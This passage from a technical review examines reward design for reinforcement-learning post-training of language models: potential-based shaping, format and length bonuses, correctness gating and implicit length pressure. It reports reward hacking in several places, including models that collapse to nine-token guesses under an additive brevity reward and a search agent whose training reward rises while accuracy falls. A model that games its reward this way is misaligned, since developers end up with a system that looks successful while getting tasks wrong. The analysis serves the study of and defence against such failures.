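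For a language model, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far. Take an undiscounted response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$. The states run from $s_0 = x$, before the first token, to $s_T$, the finished response. Adding up the extra rewards gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this telescoping. One more condition applies to tasks that end. Every final state must have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Setting $\Phi(s_T) = 0$ leaves

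$$R'(y) = R(y) - \Phi(x)$$

where $R$ is the original reward and $R'$ the new one. The deduction depends only on the prompt. Every response to that prompt loses the same amount, so the best response stays the best and the gaps between responses do not change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same result for discounted tasks, in which shaping adds one constant to the return of every policy from a given starting state.

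Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward for moves between states that does not have this form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer can assume more about the task. The theorem does not imply that every such reward does this in every task.

A potential-based term, the safe kind, has no effect on learning in standard GRPO. All the responses in a group answer the same prompt, so the term subtracts the same $\Phi(x)$ from each reward. Subtracting the group's mean then cancels it, leaving the advantages unchanged. A potential-based term can affect learning only if the training method gives credit to individual tokens or steps.

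Even then, the theorem covers only the optimal policy, not the training that leads to it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a badly chosen potential can make learning arbitrarily slow and steer exploration away from productive areas. Developers stop training a language model long before it reaches an optimum, so this guarantee would be less useful to them than it sounds.

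### Why format and length terms fall outside the guarantee

A potential-based term whose final potentials are all zero adds the same total to every response to a prompt. It therefore cannot reproduce a format bonus given at the end, which adds $w$ only to responses with the required tags. Unlike the potential-based term, the bonus can change which response is best. If two correct responses tie under the outcome reward and only one has the tags, the bonus makes that one best. If $w$ is greater than 1, a wrong response with tags scores higher than a correct one without them.

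A length penalty fails the condition in the same way, since deducting $\lambda$ per token lowers the reward more for longer responses. Suppose a designer tried to derive the penalty from a potential by setting $\Phi(s_t) = -\lambda t$ for every unfinished response. Each token before the last would deduct $\lambda$, as intended. But the potential must return to zero at the final step, so that step would add $\lambda(T-1)$ and cancel all the earlier deductions, leaving a total of zero for a response of any length.

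*Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a token-level model of response length as a potential, and it acknowledges this consequence. It states that such shaping "does not directly reward short outputs as an endpoint property". The shaping changes when the learning signal arrives but leaves the task's final criterion the same.

Researchers sometimes claim the guarantee for terms that do not qualify. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a bonus for a model's reasoning as potential-based. It sets the potential of the question to zero and the potential of the finished response to the bonus, so the telescoped total equals the bonus. Two correct responses with different bonuses then get different totals, which the standard theorem rules out by requiring final states to have zero potential. The bonus may still be useful, but the theorem's guarantee does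 not apply to it.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards that a language model generates and claims no guarantee for them. It notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate like a per-step bonus, but can still change how the system ranks courses of action. A format bonus works the same way. The model can't collect it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change that ranking.

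Critics object that if a term falls outside the safe class, nobody can guarantee that the highest-scoring model will also be the most accurate one. Defenders reply that these terms are meant to change the optimum. An outcome reward gives a correct answer the same score whether it uses one language or mixes two. A term that leaves the set of best policies unchanged cannot break that tie, so designers who want a single language must give up the guarantee.

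The reply succeeds if the true objective includes the property that the term rewards. In that case the outcome reward already had the wrong optimum, and there is no value in preserving it. If designers care only about accuracy, the critics are right that the term adds risk. The theorem also does not distinguish between a term that breaks ties among correct answers and one that lets a wrong answer beat a correct one. Defenders need a term that mostly breaks ties, and showing that $R'$ has a different optimum from $R$ does not show that it has the optimum they wanted.

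### Designers often misstate what they want

The main objection to explicit terms is that people are bad at writing them. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design rewards for a simple simulated task.

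The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger expresses this goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants shaped the reward by choosing a number for each combination of hunger and thirst, and 53% submitted numbers that failed to encode the task for at least some positions of the food and water.

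One participant set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, and 1 for being neither. These values look sensible as a ranking of the states, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, earning 0.3 repeatedly without risking the walk to the food. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked states in this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

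Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 68% had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent performed after training on them. Changing only the discount factor or the learning rate produced almost unrelated rankings, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical order.

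A format weight that works well with GRPO may be far too strong or too weak with Dr.GRPO, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and Dr.GRPO does not. When two training methods are compared using the same hand-tuned reward, the result may therefore show only which method the reward was tuned for.

The mistake about accumulation applies less directly to language models, because a model gets a format bonus once per response, while the grid agent could collect a reward up to 200 times in one attempt. Agents that earn a reward at every step are closer to the grid task, although Agent World Model's penalty can't accumulate either, because it ends the attempt. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single, simple task.

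Their participants also had an exact statement of the goal to fall back on, which Booth and colleagues note is hard to specify for many tasks. Readability is one example. Dropping the language reward from DeepSeek-R1's training would not have left a correct reward, because the accuracy reward ignored language. The objection is therefore a better argument for checking a shaping term against an independent measure than for leaving it out. In the medical experiment, doctors could have judged the reasoning of models trained with and without the penalties to catch failures that the phrase matching missed.

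## The case for paying format and length terms only when the answer is correct

People who hold the third position blame additive rewards, in which a model can receive reward for format or length even when its answer is wrong. They would keep both terms but apply them only when the answer is correct.

*H$^2$R* gives this view some support, since its hacking rate was lowest and its accuracy highest when step credit depended strictly on a correct answer. *Multi-Reward Hacking* makes the fullest case. Li and colleagues model the failure mathematically, reproduce it in training runs, and mostly prevent it with a gated reward.

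### Why an equal sum favours the easier reward

The mathematical model has one prompt and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The primary reward is for a correct answer and the auxiliary reward is for something else, such as a short response. The system being trained chooses among three actions:

- The null action earns nothing.
- The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward, and earns the primary reward as well with probability $\eta$.
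- The primary action earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$, and nothing with probability $1-\rho$.

Li and colleagues call $\eta$ the compatibility of the two rewards and $\rho$ the primary success rate. Suppose $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, so the primary action is correct with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.91$. Suppose also that the designers' true objective weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1.

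| Action | Correct | Short | Average of both rewards | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Primary | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.83 |

The primary action is right nine times as often, yet it earns less under the average, because it sometimes fails at both things and the auxiliary action never does. If $f$ is the rule that combines the two rewards, the auxiliary action's lead is

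$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\bigr]$$

which is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1. Here it is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.045$. Raising the success rate to 99% would shrink the lead without removing it.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then moves all its probability to the auxiliary action from any starting point. The theorem covers every combining rule that treats the two rewards alike, never gives a lower combined reward for more successes, and gives a higher one for one success than for none. The proof compares the two actions under the same random draw. If the draw gives both rewards, the actions tie. Otherwise, the auxiliary action still gets one reward for certain, while the primary action gets one only with probability $\rho$. A response's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the auxiliary action has the higher expected advantage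 throughout training.

The takeover can be slow and hard to anticipate. In one calculation, the primary action started with a probability of 45% and the auxiliary action with 5%. The primary action's probability rose at first, but the auxiliary action's passed 99% after 10,235 updates. With $\rho = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.8$ and a less favourable start, this took about a million updates. The training runs in the same paper lasted 500 steps, so the theorem describes the direction of change more than an outcome developers should expect to reach.

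Whether the takeover counts as hacking depends on the true objective. If the designers weight correctness by $w_P$ and brevity by a smaller $w_A$, the primary action is better by that objective only when $\rho w_P > w_A$. Designers who value a short answer almost as much as a correct one might be content with the auxiliary action.

The theorem also assumes constant success rates, whereas a language model gets better at solving problems during training, which is most of training's purpose, and may learn to solve them briefly. No action in the theorem's setup reliably produces an answer that is both correct and short. The result therefore applies to problems that the language model cannot yet solve within the length limit, and experiments are needed to determine how much those problems matter.

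### Why a small weight may not help

A smaller bonus fixes the problem in the worked example. Li and colleagues calculate that with $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, GRPO converges to the primary action once correctness has about 1.14 times the weight of brevity.

On hard problems, however, a group may contain no correct answer, and GRPO's normalization then cancels the weight of a brevity bonus, as it does for a tag bonus. If $K$ of $n$ wrong responses are short, each short one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-K)/K}$, regardless of the bonus's weight. With two short responses among eight, that is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, the same advantage each of two correct answers gets when the other six are wrong.

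Groups with no correct answer are common early in training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 6.8% of its attempts right on the held-out problems. At that rate, 57% of groups of eight would have no correct answer if the successes were spread evenly across problems, and more if they cluster on the easier ones.

Li and colleagues calculated how large the brevity weight can safely be, as a fraction of the correctness weight, when no response can satisfy both rewards. At a success rate of 0.7, the limit is 0.88. At 0.5, it is 0.52 or 0.29, depending on where training starts. At 0.3, it is 0.21 if the primary action dominates at the start, but when the auxiliary action was favoured at the start, even 0.001 was too large. Since the same weight applies to every problem in the training set, it has to be small enough for the hardest ones.

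Dr.GRPO does not cancel the weight, and in the same calculations it selects the primary action whenever the weight ratio is below $\rho$. Using Dr.GRPO with a small weight is therefore a natural alternative to gating, though it would still fail on problems whose success rate is lower than the ratio. Li and colleagues did not test this alternative, because their Dr.GRPO experiments gave the two rewards equal weight.

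### The gated reward and what it did

Li and colleagues call their remedy Trust-Anchored Gating. With one shaping term, the reward is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $R_P$ is 1 for a correct answer, $R_A$ is 1 for a short one, and $\lambda$ sets how much brevity matters. At $\lambda = 1$, the value in the main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short answer earns 1. In the group of eight wrong answers, every reward is now 0 and the model learns nothing from the length of its failures. A second theorem shows that in the same mathematical model GRPO now settles on the primary action from any start and for any positive $\lambda$, as long as $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ below 1.

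The "trust-anchored" part is a procedure for deciding which reward should control the gate. Li and colleagues train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure the copy's drift, which is how unlikely the original model would have been to produce the copy's responses. The reward that causes the least drift becomes the anchor. On the two Qwen models, the auxiliary rewards caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as the correctness reward, so the procedure always selected correctness. Most developers already know that correctness comes first and could skip this step.

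In the main mathematics experiment, any response under 200 tokens earned the brevity reward, and responses could not exceed 512 tokens. The table gives results on 1,498 held-out problems. A problem counts towards pass@4 if at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

| Model | Training reward | pass@4 | Mean length in tokens | Share both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None (starting model) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.006 |
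| | Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.043 |
| | Equal sum | 0.138 | 9 | 0.119 |
| | 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.202 | 40 | 0.154 |
| | Gated | 0.453 | 220 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| | Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| | Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| | 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| | Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

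When trained on the equal sum, both models stopped reasoning and printed a guess in the answer template, averaging nine tokens. The gated reward kept most of the accuracy, cut length by 33% and 44% compared with training on correctness alone, and produced the most answers that were both correct and short.

Other published remedies did not prevent the collapse. Training still ended in nine-token answers when each reward was scaled separately before being added, and when a weak penalty was applied for drifting from the starting model. A penalty a hundred times stronger kept the model from learning much.

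A model can collapse in this way while its accuracy improves, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the problem. The 4-billion-parameter model that only guessed scored nearly three times as high as the model it was trained from, probably because the starting model so often ran into the 512-token limit. In another run on the same hard problems, Llama-3.2-3B stopped reasoning and gave a median response of 8 tokens. Its accuracy was 0.172, compared with 0.201 for training on correctness alone and 0.179 for the gated reward.

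In program synthesis, where the extra reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, gating did not appear to lower pass@4. Qwen3-1.7B's pass@4 was 0.325 with correctness alone, 0.096 with the equal sum and 0.355 with the gate, and the gated model's programs took 307 milliseconds on average instead of 359. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern, with pass@4 of 0.593, 0.350 and 0.595. These figures come from only 185 held-out problems.

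A weight of 0.1 worked in one case. Li and colleagues also ran a version in which the extra reward went to any negative final answer, imitating a faulty grader. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the extra reward, Qwen3-4B scored 0.616, close to the 0.634 it reached with correctness alone, and gave negative answers no more often than usual. With the same weights, Qwen3-1.7B ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time. Every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 had the same result for that smaller model, though it took longer with smaller weights. The Qwen3-4B run may have been safe, or it may have stopped too early to show the problem. With equal weights, a 30-billion-parameter model tracked the correctness-only run for most of training before its accuracy fell to 0.044.

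### A gate can still go wrong

Withholding the bonus from wrong answers is not enough by itself to prevent collapse to short guesses. Li and colleagues tried a stricter rule that rewards a response only if it is both correct and short, but both models still collapsed to nine-token guesses, with pass@4 of 0.142 and 0.219.

Their figures suggest why. The smaller model's nine-token guesses were right 12.5% of the time, so guessing earned an average of 0.125 per response. The model trained on correctness alone was right 31% of the time, but both right and short only 4.3% of the time, so it would have earned 0.043 under the strict rule. Under the gated reward with $\lambda = 1$, guessing still earns 0.125, but the model trained on correctness alone earns $(0.310 + 0.043)/2 \approx 0.18$. The reward for a correct long answer therefore matters as much as the gate. A larger $\lambda$ reduces that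 reward, and by this arithmetic guessing earns more once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.3. However, a run with $\lambda = 4$ avoided the collapse and reached an accuracy of 0.254, against 0.282 at $\lambda = 1$, so the comparison shows when collapse is a risk but not whether it will happen.

Another variant automatically removed the brevity bonus once more than half the responses were short. The bonus's weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued with the correctness reward alone, but both models still finished with responses of nine tokens. They probably could not recover because a model that only guesses no longer produces worked solutions for the correctness reward to reinforce. Switching off a length term after brief use may therefore not undo its effects.

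Training with the gate also shortened wrong answers, which earned no reward. With $\lambda = 1$, 38.6% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were both wrong and under 200 tokens. After training on correctness alone, only 11.4% of its responses, right or wrong, were that short. The model writes each answer before it is graded, so brevity learned on correct answers may carry over to problems that need more work.

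That would help to explain the loss in accuracy. Under the brevity reward, the gate lowered pass@4 by 3 to 5 percentage points and single-attempt accuracy by 2.8 and 6.5 points. The drop was much larger on two Llama models with a threshold of 128 tokens, where single-attempt accuracy fell from 0.766 to 0.657 for the 3-billion-parameter model and to 0.627 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The variant that switches off the bonus also stayed above 0.6 on both models there, so the gate had little or no advantage over it in accuracy. These losses are what normally happens when a model has fewer tokens to reason with, and none of them resembles the nine-token exploit.

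The experiments are also harsher than typical practice. Li and colleagues designed the auxiliary rewards for these experiments, and the brevity reward has a hard cutoff at 200 tokens, a limit the smaller model rarely met when trained on correctness. A penalty that grows gradually with length may do less damage when added to the outcome reward. Li and colleagues do not state how many random seeds they used for each setting. However, one of their baselines is mathematically equivalent to the equal sum under GRPO and collapsed in the same way, so it effectively repeats the central result.

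### When correctness comes in degrees

A gate that opens only for correct answers needs a yes-or-no verifier. A learned judge may give one essay 0.62 and another 0.71, and neither is simply correct. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, propose Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), which multiplies the task reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

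$$\hat{R} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the response, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, a response of average length keeps half its reward, a response half that length keeps two thirds, and a response twice that length keeps a third. A response with a task reward of 0 gets 0 at any length. Because the penalty depends on the group's average, it also allows longer answers on harder problems, which a fixed limit does not.

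The reason for multiplying appears in the numerator of GRPO's advantage. Write $S$ for the length score and $\mu$ for an average over the group. An additive reward $R + \lambda S$ gives a numerator of

$$(R - \mu_R) + \lambda(S - \mu_S)$$

so a short response gains the same amount whether it is good or bad. For the product $RS$, the numerator is

$$R(S - \mu_S) + \mu_S(R - \mu_R) - \sigma_{RS}$$

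where $\sigma_{RS}$ is the covariance of the two scores. The length term now carries a factor of $R$, so brevity counts for more in a good response than in a bad one.

This protection applies only when the task rewards within a group differ or are all zero, as when a verifier rejects every response. Suppose a judge instead gives all eight responses a poor score of 0.1. Each rescaled reward is then $0.1 \times S$, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1. Length alone then decides the advantages, just as it would if all eight had scored 1.

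After 800 training steps, GR3 scored 44.0 on the 2024 AIME, averaging 8,760 tokens, while plain GRPO scored 41.0 with 12,885. On MATH500, GR3 scored 88.7 with 2,405 tokens, compared with 87.2 and 5,788 for GRPO. In a separate comparison, task reward fell with the additive version at every penalty strength tried, but kept improving with the multiplicative version.

In the same comparison, an earlier method that penalises length only in correct answers scored 41.4 and 41.3 on AIME at two penalty strengths, but only 76.0 and 60.5 on MATH500. Li, Lou and colleagues attribute this to a design that favours shallow reasoning on easier problems. The drop of up to 27 points occurred even though the penalty was gated on correctness, so gating does not make a length penalty harmless. When every answer in a group is correct, the penalty applies to all of them, and length is again the only thing that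 separates their rewards.

Li, Lou and colleagues also tried the length reward from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, but left out its scores because training collapsed. That reward never gives a wrong answer a bonus, but it penalises wrong answers longer than the midpoint of the group's length range by up to 0.5. In a group with no correct answers, the shorter ones therefore still score higher. They attribute the collapse to the lack of a correctness gate, but did not test this explanation. If they are right, a gate has to block length penalties on wrong answers as well as bonuses.

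### Paying wrong answers for format on purpose

Some developers deliberately do the opposite. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CAS*, train agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and their reward gives format credit mainly to wrong answers:

| Answer | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | 1.0 |
| Correct | Invalid | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Valid | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Invalid, but with answer tags | 0.1 |
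| Wrong | Invalid, without answer tags | 0 |

The credit for wrong answers is meant to guide the model towards the right format while it still gets most questions wrong. A correct answer gets no bonus for good format, only a deduction for bad format, which Zhu and colleagues say prevents reward hacking.

The scale keeps every correct answer above every wrong one, but when all the responses to a question are wrong, GRPO magnifies the small credit as it would a small brevity bonus. A supporter of gating would call this a loophole. Zhu and colleagues intend this effect, because the model would learn nothing from these failed attempts if the reward were gated.

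The objection is weaker for format than for brevity. A language model can reason as usual and put the result in tags, which earns the format credit every time with almost no loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues' mathematical model does not include such an action. For brevity, such an action exists only on problems that the language model can solve in few tokens. Short guesses on a hard problem can also keep earning the brevity reward throughout training, whereas the format credit stops mattering once the model has learned the format.

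With Qwen2.5-3B, CAS averaged 0.401 on seven question-answering datasets, against 0.336 for Search-R1, an earlier method for training search agents. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 0.464 and 0.400. These gains show that training can succeed with a reward of this kind, but they are not evidence for the format credit itself, because CAS also changes how many documents the agent retrieves and how much weight training gives low-confidence answers.

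The choice between the two designs depends on how often the model succeeds at the start of training. A term applied only to correct answers can affect training if the model gets some answers right in most groups. If the model almost never succeeds, the term is almost never applied, and the model can't learn the format from it. Agent World Model's penalty for malformed tool calls avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the model succeeds.

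### One practitioner's search agent

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent that went through all three designs. Its correctness reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer's words match the reference. The additive reward combined F1 with a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved passages and with penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed calls.

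At step 500, the agent averaged 26.8% exact matches on held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had climbed to about 0.50, while exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Training broke down at step 1,302, when responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so he concludes that the structure of the reward was at fault.

He describes an agent that searched a lot to look thorough. But his own table shows about one query per question at step 1,000, with a score of about 88% on the measure of support from the passages. That looks more like an agent limiting its searches, which would hurt on questions that need two or three. Either way, the terms other than F1 rewarded behaviour that did not produce more correct answers.

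Verma's repair was a gradual gate:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1) \times \text{(the other terms)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The factor in front of the other terms is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. He prefers this to an on-off gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward. His better argument is that a nearly correct answer still gets some credit for good behaviour. Since three of the gated terms are penalties, the gate also removes the penalty for searching when the answer is completely wrong.

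The book reports that the hacking stopped, but adds that the gate works only if F1 is above zero reasonably often. If almost every answer scores zero, Verma advises training on example solutions first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

The gate looked less decisive in a later test. When Verma removed it from the final recipe, the agent "survives but worse", and he concludes that gating improves the quality of training more than the chances of survival. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier collapse under an additive reward. However, the final recipe also included Clip-Cov, a technique for keeping the model's choice of tokens varied, which may have prevented the ungated run from collapsing. With the gate on and Clip-Cov off, training survived but swung back and forth. A gate with a constant weight did worst of the variants that changed the reward's form.

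Training on F1 alone also collapsed. The agent issued many redundant searches without answering better, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. He suggests that a single reward leaves the agent nothing to learn from once that reward stops improving, while several different rewards are unlikely to stop improving at the same time. This is plausible, but he did not test it separately. If the result holds up, it counts against the claim that a correctness reward alone is enough, at least for agents that are not penalized for searching.

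The evidence is thin because it comes from one practitioner's runs. In the chapters on the reward experiments, Verma doesn't say how many random seeds each run used, but the title of a later chapter, "Single Seeds, Honestly", suggests one each. Two tests of the agent's best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, also gave conflicting averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma doesn't resolve the conflict. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall in exact matches that he took as the sign of reward hacking.

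## The design choices that remain in minimal recipes

A recipe can reward only correct answers and still push a model towards a particular format or length. The push comes from parts of training outside the reward formula: the program that looks for the answer, the limit on response length, how the loss is averaged over tokens, and the choice of which responses to learn from. Open-Reasoner-Zero, rStar2-Agent and JustRL all describe their recipes as minimal in some sense, and each recipe includes at least two of these parts.

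### The answer has to be where the verifier looks

Any verifier that reads the answer from a fixed place gives zero reward to a correct answer written elsewhere, as Open-Reasoner-Zero's did. Let $C$ be 1 if the answer is correct and $F$ be 1 if it is in that place, with each 0 otherwise. The outcome reward is then $C \times F$, which has the form of a gated format reward.

If every response in a group reaches the right answer but only some put it in the required box, GRPO favours the boxed ones exactly as it would with a separate format bonus. This pressure disappears when every answer in the group is wrong, but a separate bonus would still apply.

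Hu and colleagues describe the format as "incentivized by our simple rule-based reward function alone". Shang and colleagues require two nested markers, a box inside a pair of answer tags. Before reinforcement learning, they also fine-tuned their model on 165,000 tool-call examples, among other data, partly to teach it the formatting. They kept only problems with integer answers, because rule-based verifiers have trouble identifying equivalent expressions such as $(a+b)(b+c)(c+a)$ and $(a+c)(c+b)(b+a)$. Otherwise, the reward would also have depended on how the model ordered its factors.

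In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with GRPO and a binary outcome reward. Their prompt ends by asking the model to put its final answer in a box. When a more forgiving verifier gave worse results, they suggested that a strict verifier, by requiring precise formatting, may push the model to compute more carefully. They did not test this explanation, which assumes that the outcome reward also gives the model an incentive to format its answers correctly.

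The prompt template can matter as much as the verifier. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% when given only the question, 26.5% with a template made for Qwen's mathematics models, and 0.0% with DeepSeek-R1's template, which asks for reasoning and answer tags. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the averages were 33.1%, 24.2% and 7.9%.

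With a suitable set of training questions, reinforcement learning brought that smaller model to about 40% under all three prompts. The gain was about 32 points with DeepSeek's template but only 7 without a template. Much of the larger gain probably came from the model recovering from an unfamiliar prompt, so a big improvement under an outcome reward alone can partly reflect learning to respond in the expected form.

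### A token limit acts as a length penalty

He et al. "simply set" a maximum context of 16,000 tokens instead of using a length penalty. A response that hits such a limit usually stops before it states an answer, so the verifier rejects it.

To calculate the effect on expected reward, suppose responses are limited to 16,000 tokens, 80% of finished responses are correct regardless of length, and lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4,000 tokens.

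| Average length before the cap | Share cut off | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2% | 0.78 |
| 12,000 tokens | 16% | 0.67 |
| 16,000 tokens | 50% | 0.40 |

The reward for a single response drops abruptly at the cap, but a model can't control its length exactly, so its expected reward falls gradually as its typical length increases. Going from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens lowers the expected reward by about 0.03 per thousand tokens, and going from 12,000 to 16,000 lowers it by about 0.07. Explicit length penalties can have weights of the same size. For the 12,000-token style to match the expected reward of the 8,000-token style, 93% of its finished answers would have to be correct.

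In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) classify truncation as a special case of a length reward. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with a cap of 8,192 tokens and no other length term. Its average response on four benchmarks fell from 10,177 tokens to 2,915, while average accuracy fell from 56.9% to 55.3%. Accuracy fell mainly on hard problems. More than 75% of responses to AIME problems exceeded the cap, compared with 15% on MATH500, and AIME accuracy dropped by 4.1 points. It dropped by 9.7 points with a cap of 4,096 tokens.

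Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, a study from NVIDIA, offer an explanation for why the average ended so far below the cap. Early in their training runs, all 16 responses to nearly half of the prompts scored zero, mostly because they ran past the limit. The model could learn only from the other prompts, which were problems it could already solve briefly. In one run with a limit of 4,000 tokens, responses settled at about 2,000.

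These results matter for JustRL because one of its two starting models was the same DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that this model averaged 15,956 tokens on AIME, more than the 15,000 that JustRL allowed for a response. JustRL accurately reports that responses got shorter in training "without any explicit length penalty", but the cap may well have caused some of the shortening. The paper's later test of a length penalty therefore compares a cap with a cap plus a penalty on the last 4,000 tokens, and has no run without length pressure.

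Shang and colleagues have the most direct evidence that a length cap changes behaviour. Some developers discard truncated responses so that training doesn't penalise good reasoning for running long. When Shang and colleagues tried this, the share of overlong responses rose, possibly because many were repetitive and the model no longer got a signal to stop. They went back to counting truncated responses as failures, and after each spike in truncation the model soon shortened its output.

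Their cap also limited useful reasoning. After reward and test scores levelled off under an 8,000-token limit, they raised it to 12,000. The average response grew from 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 72.1% to 77.0%. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) likewise finds that accuracy on hard mathematics benchmarks keeps rising with the allowed length. *PAEC* (2026), whose 3,072-token limit cut off about a tenth of responses at the start of training, acknowledges that such a limit may add "implicit selection pressure" against long answers.

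### Dividing the loss by response length

GRPO as originally published averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. Without the clip and the drift penalty, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}\,A_i\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the factor $1/|y_i|$ creates a length bias that has nothing to do with the reward.

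If two of the eight responses in a group are correct, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58 and each correct one +1.73. Dividing by length gives each token of a 500-token wrong response a weight of $-0.58/500 = -0.00116$, and each token of a 5,000-token one $-0.000116$. The update therefore penalises each token of the short wrong response ten times as heavily, and over many updates long wrong responses become relatively more common. Among correct responses, the update favours short ones, because each token gets +0.00346 in a 500-token response and only +0.000346 in a 5,000-token one. Whether responses get longer or shorter overall should then depend on how often the model is right, as *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

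Dr.GRPO replaces the response length $|y_i|$ with a constant, such as the token limit, so that tokens in short and long wrong answers get the same weight. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using only an outcome reward. Under both methods, responses grew as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr.GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter, at similar accuracy. Because Dr.GRPO makes two changes at once, this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from removing the length division.

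They found the same division by response length in five public implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, although the published formula does not include it. Hu and colleagues gave no reward for length, but their code penalized each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. They present the growth of responses during training as a sign of successful scaling, but this division in the loss may have caused some of that growth.

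It is unclear how much the bias matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that the effect is small in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance within a step, but larger in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of the whole response. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on wrong answers contributes significantly to longer outputs. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212, but this covers only 100 grade-school problems early in training.

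Removing the division doesn't reliably stop responses from growing, either. Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) report in *Sample More to Think Less* that responses from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus grew from 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 training steps, even though the loss weighted every token equally and the reward penalised long correct answers. They suspect that equal weighting reinforces long correct answers more than short ones, just as it punishes long wrong answers more.

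### Choosing which correct responses to learn from

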